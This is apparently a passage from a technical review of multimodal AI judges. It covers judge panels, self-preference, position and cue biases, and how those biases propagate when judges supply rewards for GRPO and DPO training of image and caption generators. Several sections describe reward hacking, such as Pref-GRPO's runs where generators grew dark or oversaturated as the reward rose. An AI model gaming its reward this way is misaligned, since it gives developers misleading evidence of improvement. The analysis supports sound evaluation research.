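Koyama and colleagues propose the five-judge version. Compared with GPT-4o, it has a much lower own-output score, and its agreement with people is slightly higher on Nebula but 2.5 points lower on Flickr8k-Expert. Its weights came from Nebula ratings, so they may not suit other captions as well.

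The researchers chose this version because its own-output score was closest to zero on the same captions they report results for, so the 0.15 figure is probably optimistic. Adding a sixth judge, Qwen2.5-VL, raised the score to 0.52, possibly because it was the third judge on the panel with a Qwen language model. If accuracy is the main concern, the three-judge version looks better than the five-judge one, since it beat GPT-4o on both datasets and needs two fewer models.

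A summary score near zero can also hide preferences in opposite directions. The five-judge panel included both DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-OneVision, yet it overrated DeepSeek-VL2's captions by 0.67 standard deviations and underrated LLaVA-OneVision's by 0.90.

Averaging mostly dilutes self-preference. On a panel of five with equal weights, a preference that only one member has counts for a fifth as much. The panel also gave moderate scores to captions by models outside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 1.84 when it judged its own captions and 0.18 when the panel judged them. This is weaker evidence for using a panel, because a single unrelated judge would not share Gemini's preference for itself either.

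Averaging may not remove some errors in reading images. Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 have different language models, or at least different versions, but all three use a form of the same image encoder, SigLIP. If the encoder misses a detail, three of the five judges may all miss it.

### The median of five editing judges

EditJudgeBias directly tests which biases a panel removes. Huang and colleagues standardized each judge's scores using its mean and spread on unaltered edits, then took the median of the five judges' scores. They measured how much each irrelevant cue moved this median. A shift of 1 equals one standard deviation of a judge's usual scores.

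| Cue | Judges with a significant shift | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the editing model | 4, in both directions | −0.002 |
| Caption describing the edit | 3, in both directions | +0.002 |
| Extra saturation | 1, down | −0.021 |
| Watermark | 3, all down | −0.067 |
| Black border | 5, all down | −0.149 |
| Made-up majority opinion | 5, all up | +0.157 |
| Red box around the edit | 5, all down | −0.235 |
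| Band of text | 5, all down | −0.281 |
| Sticker | 5, all down | −0.454 |

The median cancelled the effects of the model name and the caption because they moved the judges' ratings in different directions. The caption, for instance, raised VIEScore's rating for instruction adherence by 0.39 points and lowered gpt-5.5's rating for editing quality by 0.24. The effects might not cancel out with another set of five judges.

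Where all five judges' scores shifted in the same direction, the median shifted that way too. If the scores follow a bell curve, the sticker's effect is large enough to drop an average edit below about two thirds of the others. Huang and colleagues do not report the individual judges' shifts in the same units, so it is unclear whether the median shifted less than a typical judge's scores.

A larger panel would probably keep these biases too. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was tested separately and shifted in the same direction as the other five judges on all six cues that had moved them together. These were the five such cues in the table and a change in brightness.

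For saturation, only one judge had a significant shift on its own, but the panel's median had a small, significant shift. As a panel removes noise, a small bias becomes easier to detect and makes up more of the remaining error.

### A judge and a perceptual metric

Evaluators that work in different ways are more likely to make different errors. *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines a multimodal judge with LPIPS, a small neural network that measures how similar two images look. Both are used to train an image compression system whose decoder can produce several reconstructions from the same compressed file.

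The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees the original and two reconstructions, A and B. It writes out its reasoning and gives a rating from −5 to 5, where a positive number means that the second reconstruction is closer to the original. For each of three random seeds, it rates the pair in both orders. If x is the rating with A first and y the rating with B first, B's total is

$$r_B = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{sign}(x_i - y_i)$$

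Suppose a positive score favors the second slot, and the judge answers +3 with reconstruction A first and +1 with B first. B wins that round because the judge favored the second slot more strongly when B was in it. Comparing the two scores cancels any fixed slot bonus, much as averaging probabilities over both orders does. The system then uses the pair for training only if LPIPS also ranks B higher.

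Keeping only the pairs on which LPIPS and the judge agree gives cleaner labels but discards the other pairs. On a set of human-rated compressed images, LPIPS agreed with people 92.3% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 83.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on 79% of pairs and be right on 98% of those. The real gain is probably smaller, since both are likely to fail on the hardest pairs. The two reconstructions in a training pair also come from the same compressed file, so they may be harder to tell apart than the images in this test.

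Sargent and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured the results on photographs from MS-COCO. FD-DINO and FID compare the statistics of the reconstructions with those of real images, and PSNR measures how closely the pixels match. Lower is better for every measure except PSNR.

| Version | FD-DINO | FID | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.83 | 2.31 | 0.278 | 21.68 |
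| Without the LPIPS check | 67.68 | 2.10 | 0.280 | 21.29 |
| Without combining repeated judgments | 68.36 | 2.15 | 0.280 | 21.53 |
| Without any preference training | 82.31 | 2.40 | 0.300 | 21.27 |

Preference training improved every measure, but the evidence for combining evaluators is mixed. Dropping the LPIPS check improved FID and barely changed FD-DINO, which the researchers consider the better guide to human opinion. Dropping the check also worsened PSNR and LPIPS, though LPIPS is a biased measure here because the full method trains on LPIPS results. Dropping the repeated judgments worsened three measures and improved FID. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know which of the smaller differences are real.

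Systems trained on both the judge and the LPIPS metric had higher human ratings than those trained on LPIPS alone. At the stronger compression setting, the Elo ratings were 858 with the judge and 838 without it. At the weaker setting, they were 1112 and 1103. These gaps correspond to the system trained on both winning about 53% and 51% of head-to-head comparisons. The human study did not include a system trained on the judge alone, so it did not test whether adding LPIPS to the judge helps.

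Combining the judge's results from more seeds improved its agreement with people on a standard set of image comparisons, but the gains levelled off, as expected when the runs share the judge's consistent errors.

Requiring judges to agree can also discard too many correct verdicts. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) used a committee of fine-tuned multimodal judges to mark false passages in image descriptions. Requiring two votes to mark a passage as false gave an average correlation with human annotations of 0.573, while requiring three lowered it to 0.537. The stricter rule did worse in all four languages. A developer therefore needs some human labels to choose how many votes to require.

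### Leaving out related judges

A benchmark can keep self-preference out of a panel by excluding any judge related to the candidate. Hiding the candidates' names is not a substitute. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of text answers to medical questions, found that most of the self-preference was present whether the names were hidden or shown. Showing them reduced it by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

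In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judges affects results. Four families of open text models judged each other's answers, with no model judging its own. Judges favoured related models by 3.4 to 8.4 points, the result that Żatuchin cites. Replacing a panel balanced across the families with one of a different composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.

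A balanced panel gives the same advantage to every candidate from its judges' model families, but it still favours them over candidates from other families. If four judges from different families each add 8 points to candidates from their own family, each of those candidates gains 2 points in the panel's average score. Comparisons between them are fair, but a candidate from a fifth family gains nothing.

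Excluding judges from scoring their own family's images solves the self-preference problem, but it means that different judges score different candidates. Suppose judge A gives every image an 8, and judges B and C give every image a 6. Without A, the image from A's family averages 6. Without B, the image from B's family averages 7. Standardizing each judge's scores before averaging removes this difference. For pairwise comparisons, the tester can exclude judges related to either candidate, so that the same panel judges both.

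*DistressBench* (2026), a text benchmark of support for people in crisis, shows how excluding judges from a candidate's own developer can distort a majority vote. It uses three judges, and 11 of its 25 candidates share a developer with a judge. Removing the related judge leaves two, which must agree to form a majority, so scores fall even if the removed judge showed no favoritism. After the researchers allowed for this separately for each judge, no candidate appeared to have gained materially from a related judge. The rankings with and without exclusion had a correlation of 0.945, and the same model came first in both.

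*DLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark, avoids the need for unanimity by taking the median of three judges' scores, or the mean when exclusion leaves two. But the two rules can give different results for the same disagreement. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67. On two of the benchmark's criteria, using the mean would have changed more than half of the three-judge results by over 0.05. Using the mean throughout would score all candidates by the same rule, but one unusually harsh judge could then affect the result.

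Excluding image judges that share a developer with a generator being tested may reduce accuracy only slightly. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests generators that combine several reference images. When judges answered yes-or-no questions about 800 outputs, Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people on 85.3% of answers, GPT-5.4 on 85.4% and Doubao-1.8 on 84.9%. The benchmark uses Gemini as its default judge, although Google also makes Nano Banana Pro, one of the four generators in this test. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate, and its developer made none of the four.

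An exclusion rule should also cover shared base models and the source of a judge's training labels, since the developer's name reveals neither.

### Cost and distillation

With five judges instead of one, scoring a group of eight images once takes 40 queries instead of 8, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 280 instead of 56. This may be practical for a benchmark but not for a training run that scores millions of images. One way to reduce the number of queries is to use one judge throughout and run the full panel only on a sample, to see where that judge differs from the others.

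Another option is to train a single small model to reproduce the panel's verdicts. Koyama and colleagues plan to do this with Pomms but have not yet reported results. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that a related approach can work with a single model. It trains a visual judge on written evaluations and scores, then keeps only the part that produces scores, so the judge can score without writing an evaluation. Z-Reward's small student, which learned from one large teacher, is another precedent.

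A student model trained on the panel's scores would learn any biases the judges share, so if they all penalize stickers, the student will too. Training on the average score would also hide how much the judges disagree. Scores of 7, 7 and 7 have the same average as scores of 4, 7 and 10, but the second set suggests the verdict is doubtful. Training the student on the full distribution of the panel's scores, as Z-Reward's student learned from its teacher's probabilities, would keep that information.

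The student could also reintroduce family preference, because it has its own base model. If it reproduces the panel's judgments imperfectly, its errors may favour text or images familiar to that base model. To check, a developer could have the panel and the student score outputs from the student's family and from others, and see whether the student gives higher scores than the panel only to outputs from its own family.

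## What the biases do when judgments train a model

A benchmark averages a judge's verdicts, whereas training uses each one to update the model. Over thousands of updates, errors unrelated to a candidate's content slow learning but largely cancel out. Errors that depend on content add up and steer the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

Suppose each group of images pushes a generator 0.1 units towards darker pictures because the judge slightly prefers them, and 1 unit in a random direction, darker or brighter, because the judge is noisy. After 100 groups, the preference has shifted the generator by 10 units, and the random pushes, which partly cancel, typically produce a net shift of about 10 units too. After 10,000 groups, the preference has shifted it by 1,000 units and the random pushes by about 100.

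| Error in the judge's verdicts | Effect on training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same bonus for every candidate in a GRPO group | Cancels | GRPO's formula |
| Random errors | Weaken the signal | Training run with added errors |
| Position bias, with order unrelated to content | Weakens the signal | Inferred |
| Position bias, with one model's output always first | Steers | Inferred |
| Preference for a visual style | Steers | Drift in training runs |
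| Self-preference that varies between candidates | Steers | Inferred |

### Compressed scores in GRPO

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the advantages.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.801, 0.802, 0.803, 0.804 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
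| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.22 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Compression alone is thus harmless if it shrinks every gap in proportion. It does damage when the judge's noise doesn't shrink too. Let σ_q be the spread in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and σ_n the spread that comes from noise. If the two are independent, the correlation between advantage and quality is about

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

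With σ_q = 0.01 and σ_n = 0.03, the correlation between the advantages and quality is only 0.32. Quality then accounts for a tenth of the variance in the advantages, but the division still scales them up to full size. Training needs roughly ten times as many images to get as clear a signal as it would from a noiseless judge. Averaging nine independent scores per image would reduce the noise to 0.01 and raise the correlation to 0.71.

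Whole-number scores cause a different problem. If all eight images in a group get a 7, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If noise raises one image's score to 8, its advantage is 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if that image were really better and scored 10.

Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. Rowles and colleagues use 0.0001, which would shrink the advantages in the table's first row by only 8%. A constant of 0.01 would shrink them by 90% and those in the second row by 4%, but it would also suppress small differences that are real.

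### The illusory-advantage argument

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this division for reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the images get worse. They trained the open image generator FLUX.1-dev with several reward models that score one image at a time. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, a model that predicts human preferences, they became severely oversaturated, and quality began to collapse around step 160.

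Images made from the same prompt often look alike, and in the researchers' runs, the eight images in a group even start from the same random noise. A reward model gives such images nearly equal scores, so the group's standard deviation, σ, is small, and dividing by it turns tiny score gaps into large advantages. The researchers call this "illusory advantage". They show that the training gradient contains the factor 1/σ and conclude that tightly clustered scores cause excessive updates.

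That conclusion is too strong, because the factor 1/σ multiplies each score's distance from the mean, which shrinks along with σ. A tightly clustered group therefore has advantages of the same overall size as any other. But it still influences the model as much as a group with obvious differences, even though noise is more likely to have determined its order.

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates. A second model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares the images in a group of size G in pairs, and the reward for image i is its win rate:

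$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The indicator is 1 if the judge prefers image i to image j and 0 otherwise. Training then normalizes these win rates as it would normalize scores.

The larger spread of win rates, which Wang and colleagues list as a benefit, can't help by itself because the normalization removes it. Four images that the judge ranks without contradiction have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as in both rows of the table above. Even a judge that picks the winner of each pair at random produces full-size advantages.

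Win rates can also magnify a small gap between scores. If four images score 7.00, 7.01, 8.00 and 9.00, the advantages of the first two differ by 0.01. Converting the scores to win rates increases the difference in advantages to 0.89, because each step in the ranking counts equally.

Win rates limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven near-equal images gets an advantage of almost 2.65. With win rates from a complete ranking, the top image gets only 1.53. This could help if the generator occasionally makes a type of image that the judge greatly overrates. Otherwise, any gain from win rates must come from a more reliable ordering or a different reward model.

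### Results of Pref-GRPO

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the same 5,000 prompts with each type of reward. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements in their prompts. Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of 400 such checks. T2I-CompBench and GenEval are older tests of prompt following.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | Text in images | Logical reasoning | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
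|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 32.18 | 30.91 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 31.32 | 28.18 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 33.07 | 31.01 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 34.44 | 32.05 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Pref-GRPO win rates | 69.46 | 47.13 | 44.09 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO gained 5.84 points overall compared with training on UnifiedReward scores, with gains of 12.69 on text and 12.04 on logical reasoning. Its smallest gains were 0.84 points on grammar and 0.63 on world knowledge, where all the versions already scored close to 90.

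An ablation helps to separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the reward model. The researchers scored each group with UnifiedReward, converted the scores to win rates and trained on those. The UniGenBench score rose from 63.62 to 64.32, which is 0.70 points of the total 5.84-point gain. On GenEval, using win rates accounted for 0.85 points of the 3.25-point gain. The rest of each gain came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think.

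Even the 0.70 points may be partly due to chance. The original FLUX.1-dev scores 61.30 in one of the paper's tables and 60.97 in another, and the researchers report no repeated training runs.

The switch to UnifiedReward-Think changed several things at once. It compares images instead of scoring them, writes out its reasoning, was trained differently, and makes 28 judgments per group instead of eight. If Wang and colleagues had also trained a generator on UnifiedReward-Think's scores for single images, with several queries per image, they could have measured how much of the gain came from comparing images.

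They conclude that relative comparison is the main source of stability and that a dedicated pairwise model strengthens the effect. Their benchmark results suggest that the reward model matters more, but their sample images give some support to the conclusion about stability. Training on win rates derived from UnifiedReward's own scores substantially reduced the darkening. The model trained this way also ended with a higher average UnifiedReward score than the one trained directly on the scores (3.20 against 3.14), so it didn't avoid the dark style just by learning less. One possible reason for the reduced darkening is the cap on outliers.

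The automatic quality measures cannot confirm that Pref-GRPO avoids such artifacts. The three independent checks, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics model, all rated the HPSv2 and UnifiedReward versions above the original FLUX.1-dev, despite the oversaturation and darkening. Pref-GRPO scored best on all three, but the evidence that its images look normal is a selection of examples. The study's human ratings tested Gemini as an evaluator and did not compare the trained generators.

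Other evidence suggests that the quality of the reward model matters. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) used the same training recipe with four checkpoints of one reward model, each trained on more human preferences than the last. The trained generator beat its untrained version in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had learned from about 10,000 preference pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with 5.6 million.

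Pairwise rewards did not slow training much in Wang and colleagues' timing test, where computing rewards for groups of eight took 7 seconds per step instead of 3. Adding CLIP scores to the win rates raised the UniGenBench score by a further 0.56 points without obvious reward hacking, but slightly lowered all the image-quality measures.

### How a preference for dark images takes over

One reward model made images darker and another made them oversaturated, which suggests that each one consistently overrates a particular style. Random noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because it would shift some images in one direction and some in the other.

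The normalization can strengthen the effect of such a preference as training progresses. Suppose differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 0.03 to the scores in a group, and the judge's preference for dark images contributes 0.01. If the two are independent, the correlation between advantage and darkness is 0.32. Once the generator has learned to make good images reliably, differences in quality may contribute only 0.005. The correlation with darkness is then 0.89, although the judge's preference hasn't changed. This would explain why training on scores improves the images at first and then makes them worse.

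By this account, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a bias that the reward model already has. The remedy would be to reduce the bias, stop training on groups that no longer differ in quality, or limit how far the generator can drift. Converting scores to win rates still ranks the preferred style first, so the protection it gives may not last in a longer training run.

Reward hacking also occurs without this normalization. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it in earlier methods that train image generators by subtracting one fixed constant from every reward. That constant doesn't depend on how tightly a group's scores cluster, so illusory advantage cannot be the only cause of reward hacking.

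Later work on GRPO makes the same diagnosis but offers other remedies. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) repeats the argument that normalization exaggerates minimal differences in reward. It also discusses two methods that keep scores. One of them, GARDO, adjusts the strength of a penalty that restrains the generator. It also encourages the generator to produce more varied images.

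The other method, GRPO-Guard, corrects a fault in the cap on individual updates. The cap depends on the ratio between the current model's probability of producing an image and that of the model that generated it. According to Rowles and colleagues, who use the method, these ratios tend to fall below 1 in flow-matching models, so the cap often fails to restrain overconfident updates in favour of highly rated images. GRPO-Guard recentres the ratios so that the cap works as intended. This would limit the effects of a biased reward, whether or not its scores are compressed.

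### Rescoring candidates side by side

Rowles and colleagues added a second round of judging to Stable-Layers to counter its compressed scores. The judge first scores each layered picture separately. A script then arranges all the candidates in a numbered grid, and the same judge sees the first scores and rescores the candidates relative to each other. The researchers prompt the judge to use decimals between 0 and 1 and to spread them out. The new scores replace the first ones as the reward.

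GRPO divides out the overall spread of scores, so rescoring can help only if it changes the candidates' order or the relative gaps between them. It could do this by breaking ties between the first round's whole-number totals.

The researchers used 480 test pictures to compare training with and without the second round. In the table, "quality" is an automatic measure of the background layer, and "bad layers" is the average number of blank or hazy layers per picture.

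| Training step | Quality, separate scores | Quality, rescored | Bad layers, separate scores | Bad layers, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 40 | 0.585 | 0.595 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.560 | 0.590 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 120 | 0.564 | 0.598 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.587 | 0.637 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Background quality fell in the run with separate scores and never regained its starting level, while in the run with rescoring it fell less and ended higher than it began. But the run with separate scores had fewer bad layers at three of the five later checkpoints. Rowles and colleagues attribute the better backgrounds to the restored spread, but more accurate ordering or fewer ties would fit GRPO's formula better as an explanation.

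It isn't clear how the judge could have improved the ordering. According to the paper, the grid shows each candidate as a single recombined image, without its separate layers, but the judge is prompted to identify which candidates keep objects on one layer and which have convincing backgrounds behind the objects. A recombined image hides most of that, so the judge may have relied heavily on the first-round scores. Judges in EditJudgeBias raised their ratings when told that others had liked an edit, so the second round isn't an independent opinion.

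The paper also describes the grid inconsistently, giving a default group size of 16 but a three-by-two layout that holds only six candidates. It doesn't mention shuffling the candidates' positions. If the numbering is arbitrary, a preference for a particular cell would add noise but wouldn't favour any kind of image.

In the main run with rescoring, the number of bad layers per picture fell from about 1.65 to 0.4, and the background score rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The average reward levelled off after about 100 steps, but these measures kept improving, so a flat reward does not prove that learning has stopped. Rising rewards in Pref-GRPO's baselines likewise did not prove that the images were getting better. Rowles and colleagues relied on automatic measures and their own inspection, and did not run a human study.

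### A fixed judge for single images

In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, Chen, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a large image generator with a fixed judge that scores one image at a time. They discarded groups whose scores were too close together.

The judge rates up to six aspects of prompt following from 0 to 10, plus technical image quality. A weighted average of the aspects that apply makes up 70% of the reward, and image quality makes up the other 30%. The weights are 0.35 for subjects and counts, 0.25 each for attributes and text, 0.15 each for layout and actions, and 0.10 for scene and style. These weights are relative because the average divides by the total weight of the aspects that apply.

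A severe failure also caps the average. Suppose a prompt specifies only some objects, their colours and a setting, and an image gets 3 for the objects, 8 for the colours and 8 for the setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted average is

$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.10 \times 0.8}{0.35 + 0.25 + 0.10} = 0.55$$

Because the judge rated the objects 3 or lower, the rule lowers the result to 0.35. This cap prevents good colours from making up for a missing object. It can also magnify noise, since changing the object rating from 3 to 4 raises the result from 0.35 to 0.60.

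The model generates a group of 32 images for each prompt. In pilot experiments, smaller groups often failed to improve the reward. Training uses a group only if its highest and lowest prompt-following scores are at least 2 points apart on the ten-point scale. Otherwise, the system draws a new prompt. This excludes groups with nearly identical scores, such as 0.801 to 0.804.

But the filter does not guarantee that the images differ in quality. If 32 images are equally good, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points puts the highest and lowest scores 2 points apart on average. In EditJudgeBias, the instruction-adherence ratings of gpt-5.5 and gemini-3.5-flash were noisier than that, while those of kimi-k2.5 were less noisy. The paper's description of the reward doesn't name the judge. Averaging over several aspects should reduce the judge's noise, but the filter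 could still select prompts on which the judge is unreliable.

The share of groups that passed the filter fell during training. This suggests noise wasn't the main reason groups passed, since constant noise would have kept the share steady. The evidence isn't conclusive, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary. When fewer groups passed, the researchers switched to harder prompts and a wider range of image shapes, but kept the same reward.

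After training, the generator scored 80.97 on GenEval and 77.64 on the short English prompts of UniGenBench++, a successor to UniGenBench. The second score is close to those of the open generators Qwen-Image (78.36) and Z-Image (78.10). These figures don't show what the judge contributed, because the paper gives no benchmark scores from before reinforcement learning and no results from a run with pairwise rewards. The paper does show that the judge's reward rose during training and that selected images improved, but the reward could also rise if the judge were biased towards some style.

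The same paper reports much higher scores for a complete system that adds planning and selects from several images. On GenEval2, a harder version of GenEval, that system scored 52.56, compared with 31.71 for the generator alone. Both use the same trained generator, so the training reward doesn't explain the difference.

A judge that learned to score single images from pairwise preferences, like the one by Bai and colleagues, could also separate similar images without comparing every pair in each group. But a model trained on its scores would still pick up any preferences the judge had learned.

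### Random errors and display order

To test how well Pref-GRPO tolerates random errors, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts. The UniGenBench score fell by 1.54 points to 67.92, still 4.30 points higher than with training on UnifiedReward scores. The GenEval score fell by 0.41 points and the T2I-CompBench score by 0.82.

A small loss is what the arithmetic predicts. If the original verdicts rank a group of G images consistently, and each verdict is reversed with probability p, the correlation between the new advantages and the original ranking is about

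$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-2p)^2 (G^2-1)/12}{(1-2p)^2 (G^2-1)/12 + (G-1)\,p(1-p)}}$$

For eight images and p = 0.1, this is 0.92. Each image's win rate combines seven comparisons, so occasional errors partly cancel within the group. The test provides little evidence about bias, because the reversals favoured no particular type of image.

Position bias also acts as noise if the order of the images is unrelated to their content. The paper on Pref-GRPO refers to ordered pairs, which would normally mean that the judge sees each pair in both orders, but its request counts match one request per pair. With groups of eight images, the system sent 112 requests per step, compared with 32 when it scored each image separately. That is 28 requests for each of the four groups, and eight images form 28 pairs. The paper doesn't say which image came first.

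The order in which each pair is shown affects how much noise position bias adds. Suppose a judge compares eight images in pairs and chooses correctly, except in a random 46% of pairs, where it picks whichever image comes first. Qwen3-VL-32B has about this reversal rate on edits and designs. The table gives the approximate correlation between the advantages and true rank.

| Display order | Queries per group | Correlation |
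|---|---|---|
| Lower-numbered image always first | 28 | 0.66 |
| Random for each pair | 28 | 0.74 |
| Both orders, with half a win each for a conflict | 56 | 0.88 |

Fixed numbering does worst because the first image gets the bonus in all seven of its comparisons and the last image gets it in none. Random order distributes the bonus among the images. Real judges tend to reverse their verdicts on close pairs, where mistakes matter less, so all three correlations would probably be higher in practice.

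If each pair is shown in numerical order, a judge that always picks the first image ranks the images by number. The win rates then range from 0 to 1, the widest possible spread, but contain no information about the images. A wide spread of win rates is therefore not evidence that a pairwise reward is working.

Even with fixed numbering, position bias does not steer the generator unless the numbers reflect how the images were made. If the numbers are arbitrary, the first image is as likely to be dark as bright. But if a developer generated the first four images with one setting and the last four with another, a judge that favours the first slot would reward the first setting.

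The risk is clearer when DPO pairs come from two generators. Suppose a script always shows the new generator's image first, and the two images are equally good. The logistic judge with a first-slot bonus of 0.8 would choose the new image in about 69% of pairs, instead of 50%. If the new generator also tends to make more saturated images, DPO would teach the model to increase saturation, even if colour has no effect on the judge's choices.

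This effect is inferred from how judges behave and how DPO uses labels, not from a training run that varied the display order. Randomizing the order would turn the systematic errors into noise. Querying the judge in both orders and comparing the two ratings, as VLIC does, also removes from each label any fixed bonus the judge gives to one position.

### Self-preference in training

Self-preference, unlike position bias, stays with the same candidate when the order changes. Its effect on training depends on whether the compared candidates come from the same model.

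The outputs in an ordinary GRPO group all come from the same generator, so a judge that adds half a point to every output of a related generator leaves the advantages unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. The preference can affect training only if it is stronger for some of the outputs. Suppose the bonus ranges from 0.3 points for the caption least typical of the judge's own style to 0.7 for the most typical. The most typical caption then gains 0.4 points over the least typical, and repeated updates could push the captioner towards the judge's style.

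Self-preference scores from comparisons between models don't directly predict what happens in GRPO, which scores each caption relative to others from the same model. A judge might give its own model's captions a large but uniform bonus, which would cancel out within the group. Another judge might show no average preference between models but still favour captions with its own habitual phrasing, which would steer any captioner it trained towards that phrasing, including an unrelated one. Measuring this risk requires several captions from the same generator that are equally accurate but differ in how closely they resemble the judge's writing.

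DPO is more exposed to self-preference when its pairs mix outputs from several models, because a uniform bonus for the judge's own family no longer cancels within each pair. If the judge adds 0.8 on the logistic scale to its family's outputs, it prefers them to equally good outputs from other models 69% of the time, just as it would if they always came first. Swapping the order doesn't remove this preference. A developer could avoid it by pairing only outputs from the same generator or by using a judge unrelated to any of the generators.

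There is direct evidence that judges overrate their own captions, but the effect on training is only inferred. The inference is weaker for images, because it isn't established that judges favour pictures from their own developer's generators. But the darkening of images in training with UnifiedReward shows that a judge can change a generator's style, whatever the origin of the judge's preference.

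Evaluating the trained model with the same judge could then miss the problem. A captioner that has learned the judge's style will score well with that judge even if its captions have become less accurate. A developer can check for this by having people, or a judge from another model family, compare captions from before and after training.
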